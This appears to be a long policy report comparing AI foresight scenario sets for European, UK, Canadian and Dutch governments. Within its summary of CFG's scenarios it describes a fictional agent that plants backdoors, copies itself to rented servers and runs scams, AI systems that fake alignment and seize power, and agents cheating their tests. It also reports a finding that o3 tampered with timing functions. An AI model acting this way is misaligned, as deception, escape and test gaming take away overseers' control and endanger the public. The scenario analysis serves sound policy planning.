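Özcan and colleagues place the stories only approximately on their two scales, speed of progress and concentration of development.

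| Scenario | What happens | Ending A | Ending B | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good data runs short and agents cheat their tests | A bright winter: AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool | Decentralised mayhem: criminals exploit a powerful open-weight model | Whether one huge training run succeeds |
| Big AI | Five American companies dominate | The agent economy: Europe has a competitive alternative | Silicon blackmail: Europe has none | How far a US order against open models extends |
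| Diplomacy | An escaped AI agent frightens governments into cooperating | Licensed utopia: a treaty lets a few audited companies build stronger AI | Unstable pause: safety research lags and rivalry returns | Whether researchers learn to detect deception, and who can study the best models |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce | Whether China invades or blockades Taiwan, and whether Washington then makes concessions |
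| Take-off | AI automates research on AI | The cognitive revolution: abundance under AI management | Loss of control: the AI systems seize power | Whether the systems' goals really match people's |

The incident in Diplomacy is small. FrontierAI, the leading American company in all five stories, releases an agent called Nova, which had earlier hidden backdoors in the company's systems while helping to secure them. A user keeps telling Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency, so it uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers. It makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. By 2029 the United States and China have stopped their companies from releasing more capable models, though both continue to develop them in private.

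In Arms race, China steals FrontierAI's models with an insider's help. In July 2028 it proposes a pause in military AI and links the offer to Taiwan, but the US refuses because nobody could verify the pause. If China then invades, automated command systems retaliate within seconds and both sides bomb data centres. If China blockades Taiwan instead, the US gives way under a nuclear threat. The EU helps supply auditors for the truce, then argues successfully that it can't monitor advanced AI without building its own.

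### Big AI and Take-off in full

By early 2027 in Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind because they lack chips, and people have used open-weight models to make deepfakes of the US president. The White House decides to restrict powerful open models.

In *The agent economy*, the US bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU responds by requiring open weights for any model developed with public money. Europe's first AI "gigafactory", a very large data centre, is nearly ready, and the European company NimbusAI trains a model that rivals the best American ones at most popular tasks. Governments and regulated industries buy it. One American company leaves the EU in protest and four stay. By late 2028, agents can handle projects lasting several hours with frequent guidance, and growth has risen modestly in many rich countries. Many office workers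 struggle, while small businesses and freelancers who use agents do well.

In *Silicon blackmail*, the president's order forbids cloud providers to host the training of open-weight models above the same size, including abroad, and threatens tighter limits on chip exports to enforce the ban. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two American companies suspend their European operations. By 2028, American growth is a percentage point higher, unemployment is rising and European firms depend on the three companies that remain. Those three lobby for weaker EU rules and hint that they may leave. The Commission refuses, and within weeks American firms start pausing their services across the EU, leaving Europe struggling to keep essential digital services running.

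In Take-off, AI advances much further. FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, automate nearly all their research in 2028 and then release systems that outperform people. Terrorists use an open model without safeguards to make a virus, and a lockdown contains it after a few deaths. By 2030, AI runs whole organisations and human managers approve its recommendations.

In *The cognitive revolution*, the systems broadly continue to serve people. The world economy grows by more than 10 per cent a year and most countries pay a universal basic income. By 2032, humanity has chosen to slow down and decide what future it wants. Even in this ending, rogue systems compete for computing power, and others sometimes divert resources to mathematical problems they have developed a drive to solve.

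In *Loss of control*, most of the systems have only pretended to share human goals. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours, and the leaders' replacements all push for faster robot building. Because the systems' goals conflict, they negotiate and design a successor that will pursue a weighted compromise. Within six weeks they work out how to make it faithful to that compromise, a problem people had failed to solve for years. By 2196, only 220 million people remain, living comfortably in zones they are not allowed to leave.

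Both endings of Take-off share the same history until 2030, so an official living through those years could not tell which was coming. This is a strong case for research into detecting hidden goals, but it offers little guidance on what a government should do if that research fails.

### What a second ending shows about a decision

The endings of Big AI depend on how far Washington decides to extend its order. Comparing them shows why Europe might pay for its own computing capacity. Europe can accept an American company's departure if it has a competitive model of its own, but otherwise it may have to choose between its laws and its digital services. GO-Science's policy-off futures don't provide such a comparison, so officials must add a policy and work out the consequences themselves.

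CFG has already decided how its scenarios turn out. NimbusAI succeeds because CFG judged that a European data centre would lead to a model customers wanted. An official who suspects that the money would produce an expensive model that couldn't compete can't use the story to test that suspicion.

The endings also differ in the scope of the American order, Europe's ability to train a competitive model, and how Brussels responds. The first two differences alone allow four combinations, and CFG wrote two of them.

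| | Europe has a competitive model | Europe has none |
|---|---|---|
| US order covers open releases | The agent economy | Not written |
| US order also covers training abroad | Not written | Silicon blackmail |

A Commission official deciding whether to fund a gigafactory would learn most from the bottom-left case. A European data centre could do without American cloud providers, but it would still need advanced chips, which Washington is threatening to withhold. In the story, Europe lacks a competitive model partly because it is short of talent, data and access to customers. Europe could address these shortages whatever Washington does, although CFG may think the wider order makes a competitive European model impossible.

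None of the five stories branches on a choice that Europe makes alone, which is strange in a set written mainly for Europeans. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the set, later took a more direct approach in *Europe 2031*, a single story about a Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, he and his co-authors wanted to "wake up the European continent". A single story may well do that better than ten endings, but it gives officials only one future to plan for.

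### How CFG built the set

The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls its method pragmatic and doubts that others could simply repeat it. CFG borrowed the idea of linking groups of new capabilities to particular military and political crises from a 2022 RAND report on emerging technology. Shell's energy scenarios showed how geopolitics and supply bottlenecks (for AI, in chips and electricity) can speed up or hold back a technology. The climate pathways prompted CFG to consider inequality and how well countries govern themselves. It also drew on a 2021 story about AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*.

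The authors started with 25 factors that could change major decisions, although their published list has only 22. They kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and treated each as either true or false.

| Factor | True if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably plans and completes common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | Agents could make AI research at least three times as fast |
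| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on a catastrophic scale, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI faithful to its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
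| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China race | Both governments have big projects aimed at a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, agree binding limits on the most powerful models |

CFG dropped factors that mainly act through one of the nine it kept or result from them. For example, it left out public backlash because that would mainly slow the scaling of AI or make a treaty more likely, and job losses because they depend on what AI can do. Leaving out job losses is questionable, because capable and widely used AI might still displace few people, as in GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario.

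Nine true-or-false factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and CFG used morphological analysis to discard those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four of its reasons:

- Alignment matters less if AI can't automate research, so CFG stopped varying it in those futures.
- The US and China would not race without automated research, because AI would not be urgent enough for national security.
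- One developer can't be a year ahead while the American lead over China is narrow, unless there is a multilateral agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse matter less to policymakers than models that people misuse.

Together these rules leave 210 combinations. Automated research, alignment and the race can combine in five ways, open models and guardrails in three, the two kinds of lead and the agreement in seven, and useful agents in two (5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210). CFG then discussed these combinations and grouped them into about ten stories, so most of the narrowing relied on judgement. But unlike GO-Science, CFG published reasons for rejecting particular combinations, so outsiders can check them.

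The rule about leads is flawed because, taken literally, it excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is more than a year ahead of everyone, unless countries have signed an agreement. That developer would be a clear front-runner, but the American lead over China would count as less than a year because there would be no American lead. China catches up in some of CFG's stories but never leads alone, and European officials might want to know what they would do if it did.

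The rule about open models matters more for Europe. CFG says it left out harmless open models to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered them unlikely. The agent economy scenario partly restores this possibility, since its open models give customers a choice and cause no disaster. CFG's selection still favours scenarios in which open models cause harm, which matters to anyone using the set to decide whether Europe should support them.

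Twenty experts without direct ties to the AI industry reviewed the drafts, in a process partly modelled on the Delphi method. The published list has 18 names, including two members of the group behind *AI 2027* and the people who wrote the Canadian and OECD sets. Their comments changed the endings. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, until reviewers persuaded them that a long standoff was also plausible. The team also revised an ending of Take-off after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models.

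CFG added projections of computing power and of how well AI can do AI research. Shell combines its stories with a model of the energy system, whereas CFG derived its numbers largely from the stories. CFG's numbers don't always match its stories. It starts from a training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and assumes that the largest runs in Take-off grow at most 3.5-fold a year. The limit would then be 6.9 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2028 (4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴), but in the story the leading models have passed 10²⁹ by summer 2028. The story's total includes repeated rounds of later training, which may explain the difference. CFG recommends comparing trends between scenarios rather than relying on single figures.

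### Five takeaways and twenty policies

CFG concludes that AI may accelerate its own progress, that futures without disruption are unlikely, and that technical safeguards face growing pressure. It also concludes that AI may centralise power, which particularly threatens the EU, and that societies need resilience to keep the benefits of innovation and openness.

The scenarios can't support the first conclusion, because their writers chose which stories would have AI automate its own research. For evidence from outside the scenarios, CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times as efficient, a combined annual gain of 12- to 15-fold. Those figures show rapid progress, but not how much of it AI is causing.

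The second conclusion is the weakest, since CFG gave its scenarios no likelihoods. Its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further. Yet in A bright winter, most people have time to adapt and by 2029 see AI as one more tool. Many ministries could probably get through that future with modest changes to their plans. CFG's better argument is that existing AI is already disruptive. It cites the Hollywood strikes and Duolingo, a language-learning company that requires teams to show AI can't do a job before they hire someone. These disruptions are real but far smaller than the transformation of a whole society.

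The conclusion about safeguards has better outside support. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model tampered with timing functions to make its work appear faster. The warning about centralised power holds in only some of the scenarios, since *A bright winter* leaves AI widely available. It is more convincing when applied to Europe, because American threats to withdraw AI from the continent appear in both *Big AI* and *Arms race*, which are quite different futures.

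The scenarios support resilience more strongly than any other recommendation. Better cyber defences help in both endings of Plateau and in Take-off, so a government can fund them without knowing which outcome is coming.

CFG later used the set to choose policies for its *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators scored more than forty options for Europe on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios, and also voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty, including paying AI experts in government nearly as much as industry does, using AI to defend critical infrastructure and making it easier for capital to move between member states.

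This test makes little use of the alternative endings. For example, CFG calls a single capital market critical in Big AI without distinguishing the ending in which Europe has a competitive model from the one in which it has none. CFG also warns governments against adopting only the policies they prefer, because the policies depend on one another. But the evaluators scored each policy separately, and carrying out all twenty would require action by both the Commission and the member states. A minister who can get only three through parliament would need to know which three work without the others.

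### Foresight by and for the EU's institutions

The EU has also commissioned a foresight exercise on how AI might change science. In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, asked its chief scientific advisers how the EU could help researchers take up AI successfully and in good time, with the foresight part due by the end of that year. The Scientific Advice Mechanism, which supports those advisers, brought together 27 scientists, technologists and other experts to explore what AI-enabled science could look like in 2035. The exercise suits a research ministry deciding what laboratories will need, but a ministry worried about dependence on American AI would need scenarios that vary who controls the leading models, as CFG's do.

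The Commission's 2025 *Strategic Foresight Report* had a much broader purpose. CFG's *Strategic Foresight Report submission*, which responded to the call for evidence of 19 February 2025, describes the planned report as a framework for long-term resilience across the EU's policy priorities.

Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) wrote a foresight report for CEPS, another think tank, on how AI could change innovation and jobs in Europe by 2045. Twenty years is long enough for changes in schools and universities to affect the workforce, an effect that most of the sets ending in 2030 can hardly show.

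## AI scenarios in smaller governments

Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their country and can do little about how fast AI improves, so their officials have to plan around it, much as they do with the world oil price. They can still plan for whether the country gets the best models, what it pays for them, and whether enough people there can use them.

In *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands acknowledged that Dutch and other European companies lacked the resources to compete with the leading developers, and that Europeans increasingly depended on a few suppliers. It saw European cooperation as the only way into the market. It also wanted research into models for Frisian and Papiamento, languages that an American company has little commercial reason to serve. The country does have one strong advantage, since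 Dutch factories make almost all the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced AI chips.

It therefore makes sense for a small state to vary access, dependence, skills, language and alliances in its scenarios, but the Dutch vision doesn't. It sets out four principles and a long list of actions. For the future, it relies on monitoring, with forecasters such as Epoch AI and Metaculus as possible sources.

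### Lists are easier to find than scenario sets

Foresight units in smaller countries produce many tools for thinking about the future, but full scenario sets about AI are harder to find. Policy Horizons Canada (2024) published 35 possible disruptions and asked about 500 people to rate their likelihood and impact. Each entry describes a disruption as if it had already happened, like a very short scenario, but offers no alternative to it. *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, provides prompts that workshop participants can use to write their own scenarios. The same centre's *Foresight 2019* (2019) includes five short stories set in the future.

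These materials can start a good discussion. But to judge whether a ten-year contract with an American AI supplier is safe, a minister needs at least two scenarios in which the supplier behaves differently.

### Canada's four futures

Policy Horizons Canada is the federal government's foresight centre, steered by a committee of deputy ministers (the top civil servants in their departments). Its AI project began with ten insights, published in *Foresight on AI* (2025). A year later, *Foresight on AI* (2026) condensed 20 insights into four scenarios. The team reviewed the literature, consulted government analysts and decision makers, and talked at length with AI experts. It illustrated the scenarios with comics, stories and documents, two of them dated 2035.

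| Future | What has changed | An invented example | A problem for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | AI constantly makes decisions about people, and privacy is often out of reach | A school tells parents that their son fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates | Companies trade data about children |
| Wired for connection | People trust AI agents with friendship and love | A man has his agent reject a woman who approached him without one | Companies gain influence through AI companions |
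| Algorithms in the shadows | Organisations rush out unreliable AI | Landlords' software turns down a mother, apparently because her brother babysits at night | Victims can't find out who is responsible |
| Automation's ripples and riptides | Most jobs survive but change, and firms adopt, drop and readopt AI | One supplier's faulty update shuts down over a million robots | Whole sectors depend on a few firms |

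AI is widely used in all four scenarios. They differ mainly in the part of life they cover, and all four could come true in the same country in the same year. Unlike the OECD's paths, they therefore can't help a department check whether a plan would still work if adoption were slow or progress stalled.

Scenarios from smaller governments are better than most at showing how AI causes trouble in an ordinary office. In one example, thousands of misleading AI-written applications swamp a body that awards grants. Policy Horizons Canada also points out that when people must check an AI system's work, the system is only as fast as its reviewers. If it drafts 1,000 decisions a day and staff can review 100, the office issues 100. A manager could use this limit to question a supplier's promised savings.

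None of the four futures varies Canada's access to foreign models, which is a surprising gap for a country so close to the United States. In one, cool weather and clean energy attract a wave of data centres, but the scenario doesn't address whether hosting them would give Canada any claim on the models they run. Relations with Washington did come up at the Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe.

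Policy Horizons Canada lists implications for each future, in fields from health to employment, and leaves specific policy guidance to others. Canadians have also used AI scenarios for training. The Brookfield Institute's *AI Futures Policy Lab* (2018) describes a one-day workshop in Toronto where 18 emerging policy leaders, some of them civil servants, worked through scenarios set in 2028 and drafted policy responses. It was the first of five workshops planned across the country.

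### Dutch futures that vary access

The scenario set that most closely matches a small state's problem comes from Clingendael, an institute of international relations in The Hague. Dutch officials joined people from think tanks and the AI sector at its workshop in May 2025, though Clingendael itself isn't a government unit. Its *Scenarios for the next three to five years* describes how the organisers combined two variables, the pace of AI development and Dutch access to AI, to produce four futures, and then added a third, the availability of open-source models.

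| | Slower progress | Fast, disruptive progress |
|---|---|---|
| Little Dutch access | American and Chinese closed systems dominate, and the Netherlands misses out | Only the US and China have highly advanced AI, and the Netherlands depends on one or both |
| More Dutch access | Open-source models dominate, and states, companies and armed groups can all use them | Europe has competitive models of its own, but governments and firms struggle to keep up |

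*From Plausible Tomorrows to prompt action on AI* (Gomes and Aartsma, 2025) develops three of four possible futures into full scenarios. It leaves out the one with slower progress and little access because that future most resembled the present. This saves readers time, but officials can't use the set to check whether a plan could fail in a future that looks like today.

Open-source models were supposed to be a separate dimension, which would have doubled the four futures to eight. Instead, they vary with Dutch access. They are weak or inferior in both futures with little access and widely available in both futures with more. The set therefore has no future in which the US government withholds the best closed models while open ones are nearly as good. That future would be very useful to Dutch officials because it would show how much protection open models give.

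The scenarios led to recommendations. In one, a supplier's update puts robots or self-driving vehicles under hostile control, and Clingendael's *From foresight to execution* calls for independent audits and certification of such updates. The Canadian team imagined a supplier with no hostile intent causing much the same result by mistake. Certification could help in both cases, though urgent security fixes would need a faster process.

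Other Dutch sets cover AI as part of a wider subject. De Argumentenfabriek, a consultancy, wrote four scenarios of the digital society in 2040 for the Interior Ministry, and ChatGPT came out while its staff were writing them. The Rathenau Instituut's *Signalen voor de toekomst* (2025) uses scenarios to examine the future of the intelligence services. Its seven "no regrets" recommendations address issues the services will almost certainly face whichever scenario occurs. The research organisation TNO (2026) included AI safety scenarios in an annex to a study that also covers safety institutes and existing Dutch initiatives.

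### One rise in capability, three kinds of access

A hypothetical country shows why access should have its own scale. It has two million people and its own language, and its government decides a million benefit, tax and permit cases a year. Staff cost €40 a case, or €40 million a year. By 2030, the best AI can handle 600,000 of these cases, and the government has kept only enough staff for the other 400,000.

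If access is open, the government downloads a leading open-weight model. It pays €5 a case to run the model and €4 million a year to adapt it to the national language and keep engineers to maintain it. If access is priced, a foreign company does everything for €10 a case, then raises the price to €35 once the staff have gone. If access is restricted, a foreign government cuts off the best models, and the weaker ones still on sale can handle only 200,000 cases at €10 each.

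| Access | Cases AI handles | Cost of AI | Cost of staff | Total | Cases nobody handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | – | €40m | €40m | 0 |
| Open | 600,000 | €7m | €16m | €23m | 0 |
| Priced, at first | 600,000 | €6m | €16m | €22m | 0 |
| Priced, later | 600,000 | €21m | €16m | €37m | 0 |
| Restricted | 200,000 | €2m | €16m | €18m | 400,000 |

The world's best AI is equally capable in every scenario except the first. In one scenario the country saves nearly half its costs, and in another most of the savings go to a foreign company. In the last, 400,000 people are waiting for a decision, although the budget looks better than it ever has. The country would have been safer if it had never used the AI, because it would still have the staff.

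The government could keep enough staff for another 200,000 cases and use AI for fewer. This would halve the backlog if access ended, and would cost €7 million a year with open access (200,000 × €35), €6 million at the supplier's first price and €1 million at the later price, when AI costs almost as much as staff. This insurance is worth considering in all three futures, but an official who looked only at the early years, when AI is cheap, would probably cut the extra staff.

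Open models can also lower the price a government pays a supplier, even if it never uses them. In the example they cost about €12 a case with adaptation included (€7 million ÷ 600,000), so a supplier couldn't charge much more than that if the government could credibly switch. Switching would require engineers and a model that works in the national language, so skills and language affect the price as well as the quality of the service. Clingendael also thinks that shifting to open-source models could reduce Europe's dependence, though it warns that their quality and safety vary.

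### When the Netherlands lost access

Restricted access became real on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a state secretary at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate, answered MPs' questions about the shutdown on 31 August. They had asked about non-American users, but Aerdts replied that everyone had lost access. The Dutch cabinet had received no warning, and no European model was as good as the two models.

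The Dutch cabinet judged that an export ban on a single model would do little direct harm to the country's competitiveness, because enough good alternatives remained. The restriction had also ended by then. Aerdts added that open models were coming close to the most advanced ones, which is roughly the scenario that Clingendael's set lacks. In the invented country, a replacement that could handle 550,000 cases would leave a backlog of only 50,000.

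This was a mild test because it was short and involved one company's models. Aerdts accepted that a similar decision could have different effects later. Companies without access to the most advanced models might also become less able over time to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

MPs asked whether the government and the operators of critical infrastructure had a plan for losing the American models they used. Aerdts replied that each organisation was responsible for its own. A cybersecurity law in force since 15 August requires continuity plans that account for risks such as the loss of a frontier model. Leaving the plans to each organisation makes some sense because organisations know their own systems best, but a hundred of them could all name the same backup supplier, which might not have the computing power to serve them all at once. Working through a shared scenario could help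 them discover this problem, which they would probably miss if each planned alone.

The cabinet has not published such a scenario. When MPs asked how the country was preparing for a sudden loss of access, Aerdts said the cabinet doesn't publicly discuss its analyses of strategic dependencies or its preparations for geopolitical scenarios, because they are strategically and diplomatically sensitive. It can brief parliament in confidence. This sensitivity is the clearest reason any of these governments gives for keeping scenarios private, and it has some merit, because a list of the services that would fail first would help anyone who wanted to put pressure on the Dutch government.

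Hospitals and local councils can't base their continuity plans on a scenario they aren't allowed to read. The government could publish the general course of events, such as a three-month loss of all American models, and keep its findings about particular services confidential.

MPs turned instead to *Europe 2031*, the single story about European decline. They asked whether the summer of 2026 was the last realistic chance to change course. Aerdts knew the story and shared its sense of urgency, but rejected any exact deadline because nobody can predict when developments will happen in such a fast-moving field. MPs also asked the cabinet to reconsider its refusal to help pay for a European AI gigafactory, but it still wanted the market to finance gigafactories entirely. The story helped MPs put the problem on the record, but there is no sign that it led to any funding.

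Dutch ministers have also used forecasts. Aerdts (2026) referred to a TNO forecast about the digital future when answering questions in April about increasingly autonomous AI assistants. A previous state secretary had requested the forecast.

### Serving parliament or serving the cabinet

A foresight unit's place in government affects which futures it can publish and who acts on them. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is close to the top. Its handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, describes it as part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office. Singapore's scenario work began in the defence ministry in the late 1980s, and the civil service set up a Scenario Planning Office in 1995. In 2003 the government renamed it the Strategic Policy Office because its job had grown to include turning scenarios into strategy.

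Estonia's Foresight Centre works for parliament. Kitsing (2017), in *Arvamus tuleviku kohta mõjutab praeguseid otsuseid*, wrote as its head of research that every decision rests on some idea of the future, often one borrowed from a well-known commentator or a respected economist. The centre's scenarios are meant to give MPs a better basis for decisions. Kitsing (2025) describes a later set, *Globaalsed jõujooned* ("Global lines of force"), which varies how much EU countries cooperate and how innovative infrastructure is. Neither scale is specific to AI, but a small EU state could use both almost unchanged in a set of AI scenarios, since they would affect whether it could buy computing power jointly and run models at home.

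A unit in the prime minister's office can learn about upcoming contracts and laws and see secret information. The Dutch reply suggests that such a unit would find it hard to publish a scenario in which an ally cuts the country off. A parliamentary unit could write that scenario from public sources, and opposition members could use it to question ministers. But the parliamentary unit may not hear about a ten-year AI contract until a ministry has signed it.

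The separation between government and parliamentary foresight can be less strict in a small country. Estonia's Government Office, which supports the cabinet, has its own foresight guide and cards. In *What is strategic foresight?*, Vallistu and Lüüs-Jakobs (2025) thank Tea Danilov, the head of the parliamentary centre, for comments on the guide. Danilov also sends out trend cards from the centre, with questions about why a trend matters and what to do now. If the same few experts advise both sides, parliament may get a less independent view than the formal separation suggests.

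The Dutch Interior Ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut to study generative AI, partly because the institute was independent. The resulting *Scan Generative AI* (2024) reviews opportunities, risks and policy options but does not present contrasting futures. The institute first published it in December 2023. The government's vision, published in January 2024, cites the institute's warning that current and future policy frameworks might not be enough to meet the challenge.

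An outside body got criticism into a government document within weeks, largely because a ministry had asked for the work. The drawback is that the ministry also chose the question. For scenarios about losing access to foreign AI, it would be better if parliament set the question and an independent institute published the scenarios. Ministries could then privately test their own contracts against those scenarios.

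## What officials have done with the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three procedures a ministry can use to test a contract or a training scheme against several futures. It recommended the same three with its first set of scenarios.

| Exercise | What a team starts with | What the team works out | What it should end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backcasting | A future it wants for 2030, or results it wants in every scenario | The steps that lead there, in reverse order, and who controls each | A shared vision and a roadmap |
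| Stress-testing | A policy and all five scenarios | What helps or hinders the policy in each, who gains or loses, and what to change now | A sturdier policy, with clear assumptions and points at which to adapt it |
| Testing against shocks | A plan and a sudden change | Whether the shock makes some futures more likely, and what would soften it | A list of weak points and contingency plans |

A hypothetical scheme shows how the exercises differ. An education department plans to pay for 100,000 places a year on a nine-month course in supervising AI systems, for office workers who have lost their jobs. At £5,000 a place, the scheme costs £500 million a year. The department will judge it by how many trainees have an office job a year later.

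To backcast, the department starts with the result it wants, such as most displaced office workers in 2030 finding a new job within six months. Colleges would need enough training places by 2029, so they would have to recruit teachers in 2028, and the money would have to be approved in 2027. The department then separates what it controls (the funding) from what it can only influence (whether employers hire the trainees). If it had planned forwards from this year's budget, it might have paid for places before anyone could teach them.

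GO-Science divides shocks into three types and gives an example of each:

- A policy fails although everyone expected it to work. Governments and leading AI companies agree on safety checks, but nobody can check a very general system for every use.
- A trend stops. The big technology companies have always caught up when a rival got ahead, and this time they can't.
- Something happens that nobody expected. Safety standards for the industry win support all over the world.

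The last example is good news, which can also upset a plan. For the retraining scheme, the three shocks might be that employers ignore the new certificate, care homes stop hiring, or a foreign government cuts off access to the best AI models. If the models were cut off, firms would suddenly want to rehire the clerks who had retrained as builders.

GO-Science also gives readers six prompts, which Global Government Forum reported as recommended actions for departments. One is to consider which scenario is best for the objective the reader is responsible for. This makes it harder to agree on a shared roadmap. A team responsible for keeping people in their current jobs could prefer Slow Burn, where AI displaces the fewest workers, while a team responsible for growth would pick Augmented Growth. Someone senior would have to choose between them before the backcasting could start.

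### A retraining scheme in five futures

One stress test checks the same scheme against all five 2026 scenarios. GO-Science describes where new jobs appear in each scenario but doesn't say how many people lose their jobs, so the numbers of displaced workers here are invented to fit its labour displacement scores.

| Future | Office workers displaced in a year | Share the scheme can train | Where new jobs appear | Does a course in supervising AI help? |
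|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 50,000 | All, with half the places empty | A few in integrating and auditing AI | Some people |
| Open Frontier | 200,000 | 50% | A few well-paid ones, also in integrating and auditing AI | Some people |
| Augmented Growth | 100,000 | All | Many in the AI sector and in overseeing AI | Yes |
| Transformation Economy | 800,000 | 12.5% | Manual and face-to-face work, and work that the law reserves for people | Hardly |
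| Take-Off | 1,000,000 | 10% | The same kinds as in Transformation Economy | Hardly |

The scheme as planned suits Augmented Growth but few of the other scenarios. In Take-Off, people still sign off important decisions but almost always approve whatever the AI recommends, so jobs supervising AI have poor long-term prospects.

The department could let the number of places rise and fall with redundancies. That works in all five scenarios, but the cost ranges from £250 million in Slow Burn to £5 billion in Take-Off. It would be hardest to pay in Transformation Economy, where it comes to £4 billion while income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises. A reserve built up before 2029 would help, although much of it would go unused in Slow Burn.

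Training for care, construction and other work done in person leads to jobs in every scenario. In Augmented Growth, office workers' rising wages increase spending on hospitality and building. The case for this training is weakest in Take-Off, where robots can do complex work in many industries. But a department that offered only this training would steer people away from better-paid office jobs in Augmented Growth. It would do better to offer courses for office work too, and move places between the two each year as vacancies change.

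The stress test also shows that a scheme limited to people who have lost a job would exclude people looking for their first one. In Slow Burn, some firms lose no staff but hire fewer juniors. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Opening the scheme to first-time job seekers helps in at least three scenarios and does little harm in the others.

Judging the training by how many trainees find office jobs would also mislead ministers, because few would find them in the Transformation Economy scenario however good the teaching was. Comparing trainees with similar people who start the course a few months later would show what the training achieved in any of the five scenarios.

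In the two most disruptive futures, only half of displaced workers find new employment, and no redesign of the scheme would solve that problem. With 800,000 people out of work and 400,000 jobs for them, training might only change who gets the jobs. It could increase the number of people in work if employers had vacancies they couldn't fill. GO-Science describes both weak consumer spending, which means fewer vacancies, and shortages of experienced staff, which better training might eventually ease. The department would have to test the scheme under both assumptions, and if spending were weak, it would also need a plan for the 400,000 people still out of work.

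### How the health department adapted the set

The best documented use by a government department is an "AI Futures Deep Dive" by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Two of its officials supplied the account that GO-Science published with the 2026 scenarios. DHSC is not a typical user, because it took part in the workshops that produced the scenarios and must have used them before publication, whereas most departments will have to start from the finished document.

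DHSC kept GO-Science's framework but assumed that AI would be highly capable. It reasoned that the question for health and care is how the UK uses and governs advanced AI and who gets the value from it. It then redefined four of the other uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | What GO-Science varies | What DHSC asks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many companies and countries lead, and who can use their systems | Can the health system deploy AI at scale, and whom will it depend on? |
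| Security | Whether AI stays under control and how badly people misuse it | Can rules manage the risks without making the UK less competitive? |
| Adoption | How widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone | How deeply does AI enter health and care, and does this build British expertise or tie the system to one platform? |
| Global cooperation | How far countries cooperate on AI | Does the UK build or buy its AI, and can it influence international standards? |

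Labour displacement is missing from DHSC's list, though the department did examine effects on the workforce.

The new questions are much closer to the decisions a health official faces, but several concern British policy. The government largely decides whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how good its rules are. Including these choices departs from the policy-off design, so DHSC can't use a scenario that assumes British rules work well to test whether they would. The department could reply that other parts of government make many of these choices, so they are uncertain from its own position. That is fair for industrial policy but less so for rules on medical AI, which fall within its own field.

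DHSC chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to test the system under more extreme conditions. For each one, it first asked about readiness, who gains value and control, and Britain's competitive position. It then examined the effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and fairness. Using the same questions for all three lets officials compare them, which is difficult when each scenario covers a different problem.

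The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and officials from inside and outside DHSC. It asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each might bring. Analysts removed names from the transcripts, labelled passages by subject to find recurring themes, and used the results to improve the scenarios.

This is more careful than a single afternoon's discussion, because analysts can see when only one person raised a point, however forcefully. But DHSC does not give the number of interviews or list the themes, so outsiders can't judge how widely people agreed. The scenarios were meant to stress-test current strategies, but the published account does not name a policy that DHSC tested, a weakness that it found or a decision that it changed.

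### What leaving out the slow futures costs

DHSC dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier because it wanted futures with advanced AI. This saved work, but it also removed the two futures with the lowest adoption scores, even though the department was also interested in how deeply the health system would adopt AI.

Those two futures also contain some of the details most relevant to a health department. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care, and worries about legal liability and reliability limit what organisations let it do. In Open Frontier, people's expectations about human care have a similar effect. These limits can apply even to a very good system, because patients could refuse it and a hospital's lawyers could insist that a doctor check everything it does.

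Suppose a hospital group signs a ten-year contract for AI at £15 million a year, expecting it to replace £40 million of administrative work annually. If it does, the group saves a net £25 million a year. If staff and lawyers allow it to do only a fifth of that work, the group saves £8 million in wages but pays £15 million, losing £7 million a year. Testing the contract against only DHSC's three futures would probably miss this loss, because organisations in all three use AI heavily.

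The department also lost the scenario that might help it most with dependence on one supplier. In Open Frontier, a hospital could run its own open-weight model, but it would also face frequent cyberattacks and occasional outages caused by AI that has escaped control. None of the other four scenarios combines independence from a supplier with those dangers.

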